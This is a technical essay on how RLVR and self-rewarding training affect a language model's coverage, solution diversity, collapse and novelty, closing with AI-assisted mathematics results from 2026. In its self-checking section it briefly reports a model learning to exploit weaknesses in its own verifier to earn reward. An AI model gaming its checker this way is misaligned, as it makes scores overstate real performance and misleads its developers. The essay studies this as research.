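Overtraining is a good explanation of why many updates don't help, but a weaker one of why they do harm. Pass@256 falls only if the success rate on some question drops close to zero, and training on an easy problem doesn't directly lower the success rate on a hard one. The harm must come from generalisation. As the model learns to prefer one approach on easy problems, it also uses that approach on hard problems that need another. GRPO already ignores groups in which all eight answers are correct, yet it also reduced pass@256 in these experiments, so its damage must come from questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

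The simplest remedy this account suggests is to stop training early. With a training method that puts less weight on correct answers, stopping after 5 passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on Minerva from 77.9% to 79.4%, closer to the base model's 80.9%, but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%. A method that weights each question by how much it could still add to coverage matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, although on one of them, OlympiadBench, its pass@1 was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

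### Evidence that RLVR can add coverage

Coverage can rise if training stops at the right time. *SCARL* (2026) compared 32 RLVR runs with their untrained models on competition mathematics, using each run's best checkpoint. Every run raised pass@32, by 5.6 to 18.3 points. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' results, where the untrained model often overtakes the trained one only at larger k, and using the best checkpoint excludes any damage from later training. But it does mean that RLVR doesn't routinely reduce coverage for anyone who draws a few dozen samples.

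Another possibility is to train for much longer while taking steps to stop the model from narrowing. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) does this with a KL penalty, periodically replacing the penalty's reference model with a newer copy of the trained model. ProRL argues that base models keep their advantage only in areas such as mathematics, where they have already been trained heavily, and that RLVR can greatly extend their abilities elsewhere.

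Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, give this argument only partial support, because they found that prolonged training helped the model solve some new questions but didn't prevent the loss of others. Of the 48 questions that the second version gained, 39 were outside mathematics, but it also lost 113 there. On three kinds of puzzle, including a hard form of graph colouring, the first version stayed ahead of its base model at the largest number of tries tested. In another graph-colouring task, ProRL raised accuracy on one try from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 tries both models solved everything. On a leg-counting task, ProRL was far ahead on the first try, but with 1,024 tries it solved only 30% of questions, while the base model solved 40%.

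RLVR may also extend what a model can do by making its existing skills reliable enough to combine. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it solves the problem about once in 1,000 tries. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves the problem in about 35% of tries. Pass@k at very large k tends to understate this kind of progress, because a base model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries still gets credit for the problem.

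The model's earlier training also affects the outcome. Zhou and Li (2026) report in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* that RLVR raised Olmo 3's average pass@64 on six mathematics benchmarks from 78.4% to 82.8%. Olmo 3 had already been through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In Qwen2.5-7B, which went straight from the base model to RLVR, pass@64 rose only from 75.4% to 76.0%. Neither model lost coverage of questions, but the Qwen model's reasoning became much less varied. The share of its solutions that followed a distinct sequence of calculations fell from 78% to 44%, while Olmo 3's fell only from 79% to 76%.

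### Counting solutions instead of questions

Pass@k can't detect the loss of a second or third way to solve a question, because one correct answer is enough to count the question as solved. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) therefore built ModeBench, a set of tasks whose verifier checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it represents. In graph colouring, each valid colouring is a separate mode. In algebra, answers that reach the same result by different steps count as different modes. The other tasks involve arithmetic puzzles, short Python programs and planning under constraints. Because a program identifies the modes, the count doesn't depend on a judge model or on wording.

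Their measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same question use different modes, 1 − Σ q², where each q is one mode's share of the correct answers. It is 0 if every correct answer uses the same mode and 0.5 if they split evenly between two modes. Unlike a count of distinct answers, it doesn't rise merely because a model is right more often.

Training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL on each of the five kinds of task reduced diversity in 14 of the 15 combinations. The model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO. Each measurement uses only correct answers, so the model lost variety among its correct solutions, which is narrowing in the strict sense.

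The size of the loss varies between studies. On ordinary mathematics problems, Yu and colleagues found a modest loss of valid methods in every trained model they could measure. They made one pass over 8,000 problems, while d'Aliberti and colleagues made eight passes over a few hundred, which may explain part of the difference.

ModeBench also shows how little leading models' answers vary. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, answered all 1,024 requests on one set of graph-colouring problems correctly, but eight answers to the same problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. More sampling added very little variety. The Python problems each have several hundred acceptable results, but 512 answers to a problem produced only one to four of them.

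Seven leading models answered 99.1% of questions correctly, and pairs of their correct answers differed 23% of the time. The most varied model with under 2 billion parameters solved 27.3% of its questions, but pairs of its correct answers differed 57% of the time.

We can't tell from these figures whether RLVR caused the concentration, because nobody outside the companies can test the models as they were before RLVR. The concentration matters when the first solution doesn't suit the user or when a search program relies on getting different candidates, but it doesn't matter for many other uses, such as when someone needs only one valid colouring. Answers from two models together covered more modes than answers from either alone, because the models' answers were concentrated on different solutions.

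d'Aliberti and colleagues reduced the narrowing by storing one example of each solution that the model discovered and training on all of them equally.

### Where solutions disappear in Countdown

To find out where in a solution the narrowing happens, Zhou and Li used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9, as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 or as (9 − 5) × 7 − 4. A program can list every valid solution, so researchers can see which ones a model never finds. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older policy-gradient method, and sampled 320 answers to each of 150 new puzzles at several points:

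| | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Zhou and Li report that solution coverage fell 67%, from 33.7% at step 50 to 11.1% at step 275. They measure from step 50 because the base model, which found even fewer solutions, wrote fewer than 3% of its answers in the required format. That is reasonable for studying how narrowing happens, but this run can't show that RLVR leaves a model with fewer solutions than it began with. Early training made many solutions available, and later training removed most of them. Accuracy rose almost sixfold between steps 50 and 275, not "more than fiftyfold" as they write. Accuracy in their table is highest at step 150, and the last 125 steps made the model worse on all three measures.

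The narrowing also occurred on the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275, where the share of valid solutions it found fell from 56% to 29%. In a separate series of models trained with GRPO, solution coverage also fell, from 46.7% at step 25 to 26.8% at step 450, while accuracy rose from 12.1% to 42.9%.

Zhou and Li then looked for where in a solution the model's preferences had changed. They used a program to generate 1,530 valid solutions and compared the probability the model gave each token at training steps 25 and 275. Up to the first arithmetic operator, the log-probability fell by an average of 4.50 per token, making each token about 90 times less likely. After that point it fell by only 0.28, or a factor of 1.3. The largest drop was on the first number, which helps determine which solutions remain possible. So the trained model had mostly stopped starting these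 solutions, but given the start, each later token was nearly as likely as before.

The same thing can happen in ordinary mathematics. One GSM8K problem asks how many cookies a baker made last year, given that the baker planned to make twice as many this year, made 15 more than planned, dropped 5 and has 110 left. Qwen2.5-7B worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. After RLVR, it never did so in 64 tries, and most of its solutions set up an equation. It still solved the problem, so pass@64 was 100% before and after RLVR.

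### Erased, or only made unlikely?

The model could still finish some of the lost solutions when given an opening, which suggests that training had not erased them. Zhou and Li started the model's answer with a few words, such as "Let me try: 4 ×", and left the rest to the model. At training step 275, the model completed a valid solution from the given opening 21.2% of the time, but it produced a solution of that kind only 1.8% of the time when it chose its own opening. Choosing the rest of the solution at random would succeed about 7% of the time, so the opening alone doesn't explain the model's success rate. The model had also become better at finishing from a given opening since step 50, when it succeeded 11.3% of the time.

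The most direct test used 28 openings that led to solutions at step 50 but never appeared in a successful answer among the 320 samples at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these openings, the model completed them 52.9% of the time at step 275, compared with 47.5% at step 50. The difference is within the margin of error, so there is no sign that the model had lost the ability to carry out these solutions. They also gave the RLVR model first calculations that the base model had used but the RLVR model had dropped. It then reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% of the time on MATH-500.

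Recovering the solutions without such help is harder. Asking the Countdown model for a different method raised solution coverage from 11.1% to only 12.5%, and a higher temperature raised it to 12.7% with a small loss of accuracy. When Zhou and Li blended the weights of the model's upper layers with those from step 50, coverage rose to 15.2%, a relative gain of 37%, and accuracy didn't fall. Drawing half of the samples from the step-50 model and half from the final one raised coverage to 21.1% but reduced accuracy from 27.8% to 16.1%. Both methods bring back preferences from an earlier model, so the evidence that the final model still had them comes only from the supplied openings.

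RLVR makes the solutions that researchers have been able to test unlikely, but doesn't erase them. The difference may not matter to someone who can only draw more samples. The Countdown model stopped solving 33 puzzles between steps 50 and 275, and even 2,048 samples per puzzle didn't recover any of them. Yet when Zhou and Li inserted a workable first number and operator into the model's own failed attempts at these puzzles, it reached a valid solution 17.6% of the time. This method requires knowing a workable opening, which a program can supply for Countdown but usually not for an unsolved mathematics problem.

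## The model's own confidence as the verifier

An answer checker needs an answer key, and someone has to write unit tests. Developers can do without either by rewarding a model for outputs it is already confident in. The verifier's confidence is then the reward, so this is the purest case of training a model toward outputs its verifier is confident about.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of training a model on its own confidence to earlier research on classifiers that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. That research assumed that few examples lie near the boundary between two classes, so a good classifier should be confident about most examples. Entropy minimisation, from 2004, trains the classifier to be less uncertain about the unlabelled examples. Pseudo-labelling, from 2013, treats the classifier's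 most confident predictions as true labels. Either method can train the classifier towards its own early mistakes.

### Turning confidence into a reward

Suppose a model writes an output of T tokens. Let pₜ be the probabilities it gives to every possible token at position t, and pₜ(yₜ) the probability of the token it actually writes. He and colleagues compare these rewards, among others:

| Reward | Formula |
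|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ), where U gives every token the same probability |
| Negative entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ), where H is entropy |
| Sequence probability | p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_T(y_T) |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σ log pₜ(yₜ) |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among N samples, otherwise 0 |

Self-certainty and negative entropy depend on the whole distribution at each position, and both are high when the model strongly favours a few tokens. Sequence probability also favours short outputs. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token output scores 0.81 and a ten-token output scores 0.35. Averaging the log-probabilities removes the advantage of being short.

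Majority vote counts final answers and ignores the wording of the responses. Despite the name, the winning answer may have far less than half the votes. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses the vote as a reward to train a model on the same questions it is being asked to answer.

Rewarding sequence probability and rewarding agreement with a vote among sampled answers can favour different answers. Suppose a model can reach answer A through only one text, which has a probability of 5%, and answer B through a hundred differently worded texts, each with a probability of 0.4%. Sequence probability favours A's text, but B wins the vote because its texts have a total probability of 40%.

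### How the most common answer takes over

With majority voting, the effect of training on one question follows from the general optimum under a KL penalty. Let p be the total probability of outputs that end in the most common answer.

1. Sample a group of outputs, and give a reward of 1 to those with the most common answer and 0 to the rest.
2. The optimum multiplies the probability of each rewarded output by e^(1/β) and that of every other output by e⁰, which is 1.
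3. The probabilities now add up to p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p. Dividing by this total gives the most common answer a new share of p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).
4. Make the new model the reference for the KL penalty and repeat.

At β = 0.5, e^(1/β) is about 7.39. A share of 0.40 becomes 2.96 / 3.56 = 0.83 after one round and 0.97 after two. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If it is right, accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 97%. If it is wrong and the right answer started at 30%, the right answer falls to 8% and then to 1%.

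The second round has this effect only because the reference changed; with a fixed reference, the share would stay at 0.83. But developers usually set β much lower. At β = 0.005, which He and colleagues tried, the factor is e²⁰⁰, so the first round's optimum already gives other answers almost no probability. This may be why their penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps, although they attribute this to a conflict between the reward and the penalty.

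Real training moves only part of the way to the optimum at each step. He and colleagues prove that the most common answer's share still approaches 1 if that answer never changes and every update raises its share. Both conditions held when they trained a model separately on each of four mathematics problems. The most common answers rose from 7 to 15% of the samples to more than 98% after 50 steps.

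In theory, training ends with the base model's outputs filtered to those that give the winning answer. If that answer is right, training need not remove any method of solution, but if it is wrong, training removes every correct solution.

### Sharpening and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards outputs that score higher on a reward computed by the model itself. They mostly study the simplest such reward, the log-probability of the whole output under the base model. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal distribution is proportional to π_base(y)^(1 + 1/β). At β = 0.5 the exponent is 3, so odds of 2 to 1 between two outputs become 8 to 1. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely output.

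This kind of training can't add information the model lacks, but it can make existing knowledge easier to use. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given text, but finding its most likely text is computationally hard in the worst case. Choosing the most likely token at each step often fails to find that text. When Huang and colleagues sampled 50 outputs and kept the most likely one, accuracy was often higher than when they chose token by token, across several models and tasks. If the model is trained to imitate the kept outputs, users don't need to do this sampling themselves.

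To learn the most likely output from samples, training has to come across it. Huang and colleagues measure how hard this is with a coverage coefficient,

C = average over prompts of 1 / π_base(y\* | x),

where y\* is the most likely output for prompt x. If its probability is 1 in 1,000 for every prompt, C is 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the base model and evaluates its probabilities needs a number of samples that grows at least roughly in proportion to C. Filtering and imitation come close to this limit.

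Because C averages reciprocals, a few prompts can dominate it. If y\* has a probability of 1 in 10 for 99% of prompts and 1 in a million for the rest, C is about 10,000. Reinforcement learning can avoid the dependence on coverage by adding a bonus for exploring unfamiliar outputs, provided what the model learns from one output carries over to others. Exploration makes it easier to find the output the base model is most confident in, but that output may still be wrong.

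### When a model judges better than it answers

Self-training can raise accuracy only if the model's scores help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Song and colleagues measure this with the generation-verification gap, the accuracy of a model's outputs after it filters or reweights them by its own scores, minus their accuracy before. If 60% of all outputs are correct and 70% of the outputs the model accepts are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points. Training on the accepted outputs should raise accuracy by about that much.

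The gap varies greatly between tasks. On factual questions it was below one point for every Qwen-2 model tested, including the largest, which answered 41% correctly. A model that can't answer a factual question probably can't recognise the correct answer either. On 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, the largest model solved 8.8%, and filtering raised this to 25.8%. Three smaller models gained nothing, even though a completed sudoku is easy to check in principle, so the gain depends on how well the particular model can check.

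The gap also closes quickly. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on accepted solutions that the models had generated for school-level word problems. After two or three rounds, the gap was nearly zero at every model size. Part of the early improvement in the two smaller models came from learning the required answer format rather than from better judgement.

Over these rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. RLVR with an answer key often has the same effect, but self-grading adds another possible cause. Song and colleagues suggest that models fail to recognise correct answers they rarely give, and so settle on wrong ones.

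### Accuracy rises, then falls

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority voting and tested it on three sets of competition questions. At first it matched or beat a model trained with the true answers. After that, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the problems.

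Different rewards led to different failures. Sequence probability produced shorter and shorter answers. Negative entropy and average log-probability produced repetition, because a model can predict repeated text with great confidence. Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly. He et al. conclude that every reward of this kind eventually fails, but their evidence is weaker for self-certainty. Training with self-certainty stayed stable for every number of samples per question they tried, although it also brought little improvement.

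They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using average log-probability as the reward. The model's default answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it already gave.

The paper's experiments support a weaker claim than the one in its abstract, that the timing of collapse depends on the model "rather than engineering choices". Some engineering choices mattered a great deal. When the researchers split each batch into many small updates, so that later updates relied on outdated votes, the model collapsed within 20 steps. With 32 samples per question, it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With 8 or fewer, it lasted a full pass through the data. More samples make each vote more reliable, but they also push the model harder towards the winning answer.

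Differences between models were just as large. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a version first trained on worked examples lasted longer. A small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed stable throughout. Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, so larger models weren't more stable.

He et al. use these differences to test which models are worth training with RLVR. They calculate reward accuracy, the share of samples whose majority-vote reward matches the reward the true answer would give. The model collapse step is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary RLVR with true answers. The test predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did, and it used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training runs.

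The test needs an answer key, although the paper presents it as needing none. Training works without one, but measuring reward accuracy requires comparing the votes with the true answers. There is also little evidence that the test can make fine distinctions between models. In the version that uses the least compute, three models collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and four between steps 112 and 195, so the results mainly separate a weak group from a strong one.

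### Why training on more questions can cause collapse

He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on training sets of different sizes. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. In one run, they chose 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and the model still improved on other competition questions. The early gains therefore don't require correct labels. Earlier work they cite attributes such gains to learning the output format.

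A proposed explanation for why small training sets are safe is that a model can memorise a few answers without changing much else. The KL divergence from the base model was only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512 problems.

The theory of a single question can't explain this pattern, since it predicts that each question settles on its own most common answer regardless of how many other questions there are. It also can't explain some of the successes. He and colleagues report that after TTRL on a set of competition problems, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right 68.1% of the time, while a majority vote over 1,024 answers from the base model was right on only 50.8% of the problems. Training couldn't have beaten that vote if it had only made the model more likely to give its initial most common answer to each question. Learning on one question must affect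 the answers to others, sometimes for the better.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analyses how such effects can also cause collapse. The model has N questions, each with two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on question i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to that question alone, v is common to all the questions, and λ is the strength of the common part. In a language model, v could stand for a liking for one number or one format. Collapse then happens as follows:

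1. With three samples per question, voting changes zᵢ at an average rate proportional to F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of +. This favours whichever answer is already ahead.
2. Each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v receives the signal from every question.
3. If half of the questions lean towards + and half towards −, their effects on v cancel. Random sampling soon upsets this balance slightly.
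4. While the questions are undecided, with p between about 21% and 79%, a small shift in v strengthens itself. Once they are more decided than that, such shifts die away.

The outcome depends on whether the questions settle before v carries them all to one side. More questions mean slower settling, and so more time for v to grow. In Ding's simulations, collapse set in at about

N = 2.6 / (λ² · ln(F_max / F_start)),

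where F_start is the initial value of F for a question leaning towards + and F_max, about 0.096, is its highest value. If λ = 0.1 and each question starts with 62% for its preferred answer, the formula gives about 510 questions, and the simulations gave 536. The similarity to the threshold for real models means little, because λ was a free choice.

Ding then trained a small Transformer to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. With more training questions, it more often ended up giving the same answer to every question. A second version always reversed its answer when the two halves of the input were swapped, so no update could push all its answers the same way. This version collapsed only after Ding added a common bias back in, which is good causal evidence that collapse in this network required a shared direction. The theory was much less useful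 for predicting individual outcomes, since forecasts based on the initial network were right in 71% of cases, no more often than forecasting collapse every time.

Language models can collapse in the same extreme way. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems with majority voting, and the models eventually gave the same final answer to whole batches of different questions. Their remedy still bases the reward on the final answers, but it excludes the answer tokens from the updates and trains only the reasoning and formatting. It also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a reward for each answer equal to the fraction of sampled answers that match it.

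With the answer tokens left out, training remained stable in all three models tested. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained on true answers and 41.4% with ordinary majority voting. The majority-voting figure comes from the best checkpoint before collapse, so the gain over stopping at the right moment is small. The main advantage is that developers don't have to find that moment. Leaving out the answer tokens blocks the most direct route to collapse, but reasoning that leads to a popular wrong answer still gets a high reward.

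### Answers lost in test-time training

He and colleagues recommend TTRL as a safe use of these rewards, because test sets are usually small. When they trained on 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and stayed up. But they judged safety by average accuracy, which can hide a loss of coverage. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, measured both for two models:

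| | AIME 2024, one try | AIME 2024, pass@16 | Six benchmarks, one try | Six benchmarks, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 10.4% | 35.5% | 31.3% | 63.3% |
| After TTRL | 10.8% | 14.9% | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| After GRPO with true answers | 22.0% | 45.5% | 45.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 11.0% | 35.4% | 31.1% | 66.1% |
| After TTRL | 13.6% | 28.4% | 38.2% | 59.5% |
| After GRPO with true answers | 26.5% | 55.3% | 50.6% | 74.2% |

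On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the smaller model's coverage at 16 tries fell from 35.5% to 14.9%, or by about six questions, while its accuracy on one try hardly changed. The larger model's accuracy on one try improved more, and its coverage fell less. GRPO with true answers improved every figure in the table, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce coverage at 16 tries, and the reward seems to have caused the drop.

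### When an exploration bonus prevents collapse

Developers often try to prevent collapse with a bonus for variety, and find its strength by trial and error. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong it must be. They start with one question that has n possible answers and reward each answer by its current probability, which is the chance that another sample agrees with it. A second term, with coefficient c, pulls all the answers towards equal probability. There are three cases:

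- If c is below 1/n, the model always ends up strongly favouring one answer.
- If c is above n / (4(n − 1)), it always spreads out, even from a collapsed start.
- In between, the start decides. If one answer leads with a share M of less than half and the others are equal, preventing collapse takes a c above M(1 − M) · n/(n − 1).

With ten answers, the two boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. If the leading answer has 20% of the probability, the coefficient needed is 0.18, and at 40% it is 0.27. Preventing a collapse therefore takes the smallest coefficient early in training, and reversing one takes the largest.

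Hwang and Hwang tested reversal of the collapse on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which answered each of 64 ten-option questions with a single letter. For groups of 16 samples, the theoretical upper boundary for the coefficient is 0.243. As they slowly raised the coefficient, the collapsed model's answers spread out again at or very close to that value.

Open-ended questions have no fixed list of answers, so the bonus has to be calculated from the samples. Hwang and Hwang give each sample a bonus of c · log(1/s), where s is its answer's share of the group. When the model has nearly collapsed to one answer, a typical mixed group of G samples has G − 1 with the leading answer and one with a different answer. The sample with the different answer gets a reward of c · log G, and the others each get 1 + c · log(G/(G − 1)). The different answer therefore gets the larger reward if c · log(G − 1) is more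 than 1. For groups of eight, c must exceed 1/log 7, or about 0.514.

This holds if the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides it by the group's standard deviation. Near collapse, that deviation is small, so dividing by it amplifies the majority-vote reward. A bonus added after the division isn't amplified, so it has to be about two to three times as large.

They checked this by running TTRL on 128 competition problems, chosen so that the most common answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66 to 79% of the tracked problems had collapsed to one answer. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division cut this to 0 to 2%, but adding the same bonus after the division left it at 62 to 77%.

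The bonus that prevented collapse raised pass@32 from 56.1% to 71.0% but lowered accuracy on one try from 48.1% to 36.5%. The untrained model scored 35.4% on one try, so the bonus removed nearly all of the gain from training. The extra coverage was also of limited use when a separate reward model chose the best of 32 answers. Accuracy was then 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it, both below the untrained model's 60.3%.

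Such a bonus also can't correct a wrong majority answer. Hwang and Hwang prove that if the reward and the bonus treat all answers alike, the answers to a single question keep their order of probability. The right answer may remain the second most likely, but it can't become the most likely. In real models, learning from other questions can still change the order.

### Adding a separate check

To overturn a wrong majority, training needs a signal that tells answers apart by something other than their popularity. Li and colleagues get one by asking the model to check its own candidate answers. They found that checking picked the right answer more often than voting did mainly when the votes were widely split, with an advantage that peaked above five points. Their method therefore treats questions differently according to the winning answer's share of the votes:

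- **High agreement:** the winner becomes the label, and the model also practises checking against it. Among the outputs with that answer, those of unusual length earn a small bonus.
- **Medium agreement:** the winner becomes the label without a check.
- **Low agreement:** the model checks each leading candidate several times. Of the candidates that pass more than half of their checks, the most common becomes the label. If none passes, training skips the question, which may filter out hard problems.

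With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 42.5% on one try and 70.0% on pass@16 across the six benchmarks. Both scores are far above those of ordinary TTRL, and the pass@16 score almost equals that of GRPO with true answers. It is unclear whether the model also uses more ways of solving problems, since a response's unusual length is a crude sign that it takes a different approach.

He et al. tested self-checking on the number puzzle Countdown. The model wrote an expression, then answered a second prompt asking whether the expression used the right numbers and gave the right result. Its verdict was the reward. Two Qwen3 base models became more accurate this way than with average log-probability as the reward, and neither collapsed during the experiment. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model learned to exploit weaknesses in its own checking, but then partly recovered.

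The checker's skill mattered here too. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model started above 60% accuracy and passed 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base version learned with only one of them. He and colleagues classify this reward as external because the arithmetic is right or wrong regardless of the model's confidence. But the model still does the arithmetic and gives the verdict, so the reward's reliability depends on how well the model checks.

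## Whether novelty is lost

A narrowed model gives fewer kinds of answer, but those answers could still be original. Training against a verifier could therefore reduce variety without reducing novelty. Whether it reduces novelty depends on what the model's outputs are compared with.

### Three meanings of novelty

An output is new to the base model if the base model would almost never produce it. It is new to the verifier if it is unlike the examples the verifier learned from, and new to the world if nobody has produced it before. Each can occur without the other two. Suppose a developer uses RLHF to turn a base model into a chatbot, with a reward model fitted to ordinary English conversations:

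| Output | New to the base model | New to the verifier | New to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd be happy to help with that!" | Yes | No | No |
| The next lines of a famous Old Norse poem, after the user quotes the start | No | Yes | No |
| A limerick about the user's cat | No | No | Yes |

The limerick shows that an output isn't worth much just because it is new to the world. The alleged harm is losing outputs that are both new and good.

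"New to the base model" has to refer to ideas rather than exact texts, because every long text is improbable, even an unoriginal one. If the average token has a probability of 0.7, any particular text of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁵. "New to the verifier" applies only to verifiers that learn from examples. A reward model has to extrapolate when it scores outputs unlike its training examples, but Lean applies the same rules to every proof.

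It can be hard to tell whether something is new to the world. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that tracks the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them went from "open" to "solved", but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier without anyone updating the list.

Diversity is neither necessary nor sufficient for novelty, since a model could give the same original proof of Pythagoras' theorem every time, or fifty different proofs that are all already known. Diversity can still help a model find something new. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that harder theorems may be solvable only through rare derivations, which a narrowed model is less likely to try.

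### Can reweighting produce anything new?

Sceptics argue that training against a verifier can't produce novelty because it only moves probability between outputs that the base model already produces. The filtered model makes this precise. It gives output y the probability

π_base(y) · v(y) / Z,

where v(y) is 1 if the verifier accepts y and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the share of the base model's outputs that the verifier accepts. An output with a base probability of zero keeps a probability of zero.

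The formula is right, but it doesn't support the conclusion. A language model gives nearly every text some probability, and so does a program that picks tokens at random. If that were enough to make an output not new, almost nothing a person could write would be new either. The formula also allows very large changes in probability. If the verifier accepts one in a billion of the base model's outputs, Z is 10⁻⁹, and the target multiplies the probability of each accepted output by a billion. A proof that the base model would practically never write could become the trained model's usual answer.

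A better version of the argument is that training can directly reinforce only the outputs it samples, and it will never sample a proof that the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing. This limit is real and fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that base models could already solve nearly everything their trained versions could. But there are several ways around it.

Training pools samples from many questions, so it can find techniques that are very rare on any single question. Suppose an unusual technique has a probability of 1 in 100,000 in each sample. With 10,000 questions and eight samples of each, it appears 0.8 times per pass on average, and it is almost certain to appear within ten passes. If it is the only success in its group, GRPO reinforces it strongly, and the update may also make it more likely on similar questions. Many such updates can make the technique common.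 Training can also make separate skills reliable enough to combine into long solutions that the base model would almost never complete.

Search can also continue after training. An approach with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 attempts, and a checker can pick out the attempt that worked. The formula also applies only to a single prompt. Adding the model's failed attempts, a checker's error messages or a mathematician's suggestion creates a new prompt, which may make a previously very unlikely approach likely.

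So training against a verifier can produce novelty in principle, but it may still discourage novelty in practice, because it tends to make the likelier of two correct answers even more likely relative to the other. How much this matters probably depends on the task. On a problem with a well-known solution, the familiar approach works and displaces unusual ones. On an open problem, the familiar approaches have usually failed already, so a sound verifier rejects them and they gain no advantage. A familiar poem, however, can score highly, and raters' taste for typical text favours it further, as does any penalty on outputs that are unfamiliar to the verifier.

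### The mathematics of 2026

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from mathematics. In six papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central problem in the study of shapes. Under the conjecture, any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) notes that mathematicians had already settled the three-dimensional case, the cases above four dimensions and the version about continuous matching, leaving only this question open. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, while the papers claim there are infinitely many.

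The result is new, but some of the methods already existed. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, explains that the papers contain two proofs. The one checked in Lean uses monopoles, which come from physics. The other uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison had defined with two colleagues, and follows a research programme that Morrison helped to develop.

Two weeks earlier, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, found with the company's model Claude, consists of 175,187 Lean files. Rubinstein (2026) compiled all of them for *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker also accepted the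 proof.

In Alpöge's account, both he and Claude made important contributions. Alpöge had the idea of combining two very different methods that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided the work to a comparable setting for the real problem. Claude then supplied dozens of steps that left Alpöge "in awe". The proof developed from an argument by the mathematician Stepanov for a related problem, which relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude were exploring chains of theta lifts, an existing construction in number theory, as a substitute. In one of those steps, Claude suggested that for a sum of length X, the chain should have √X links. Alpöge thought this one line would astonish other mathematicians.

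These results are part of a much larger trend. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder reports that AIs, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and sees no precedent for this in the history of science.

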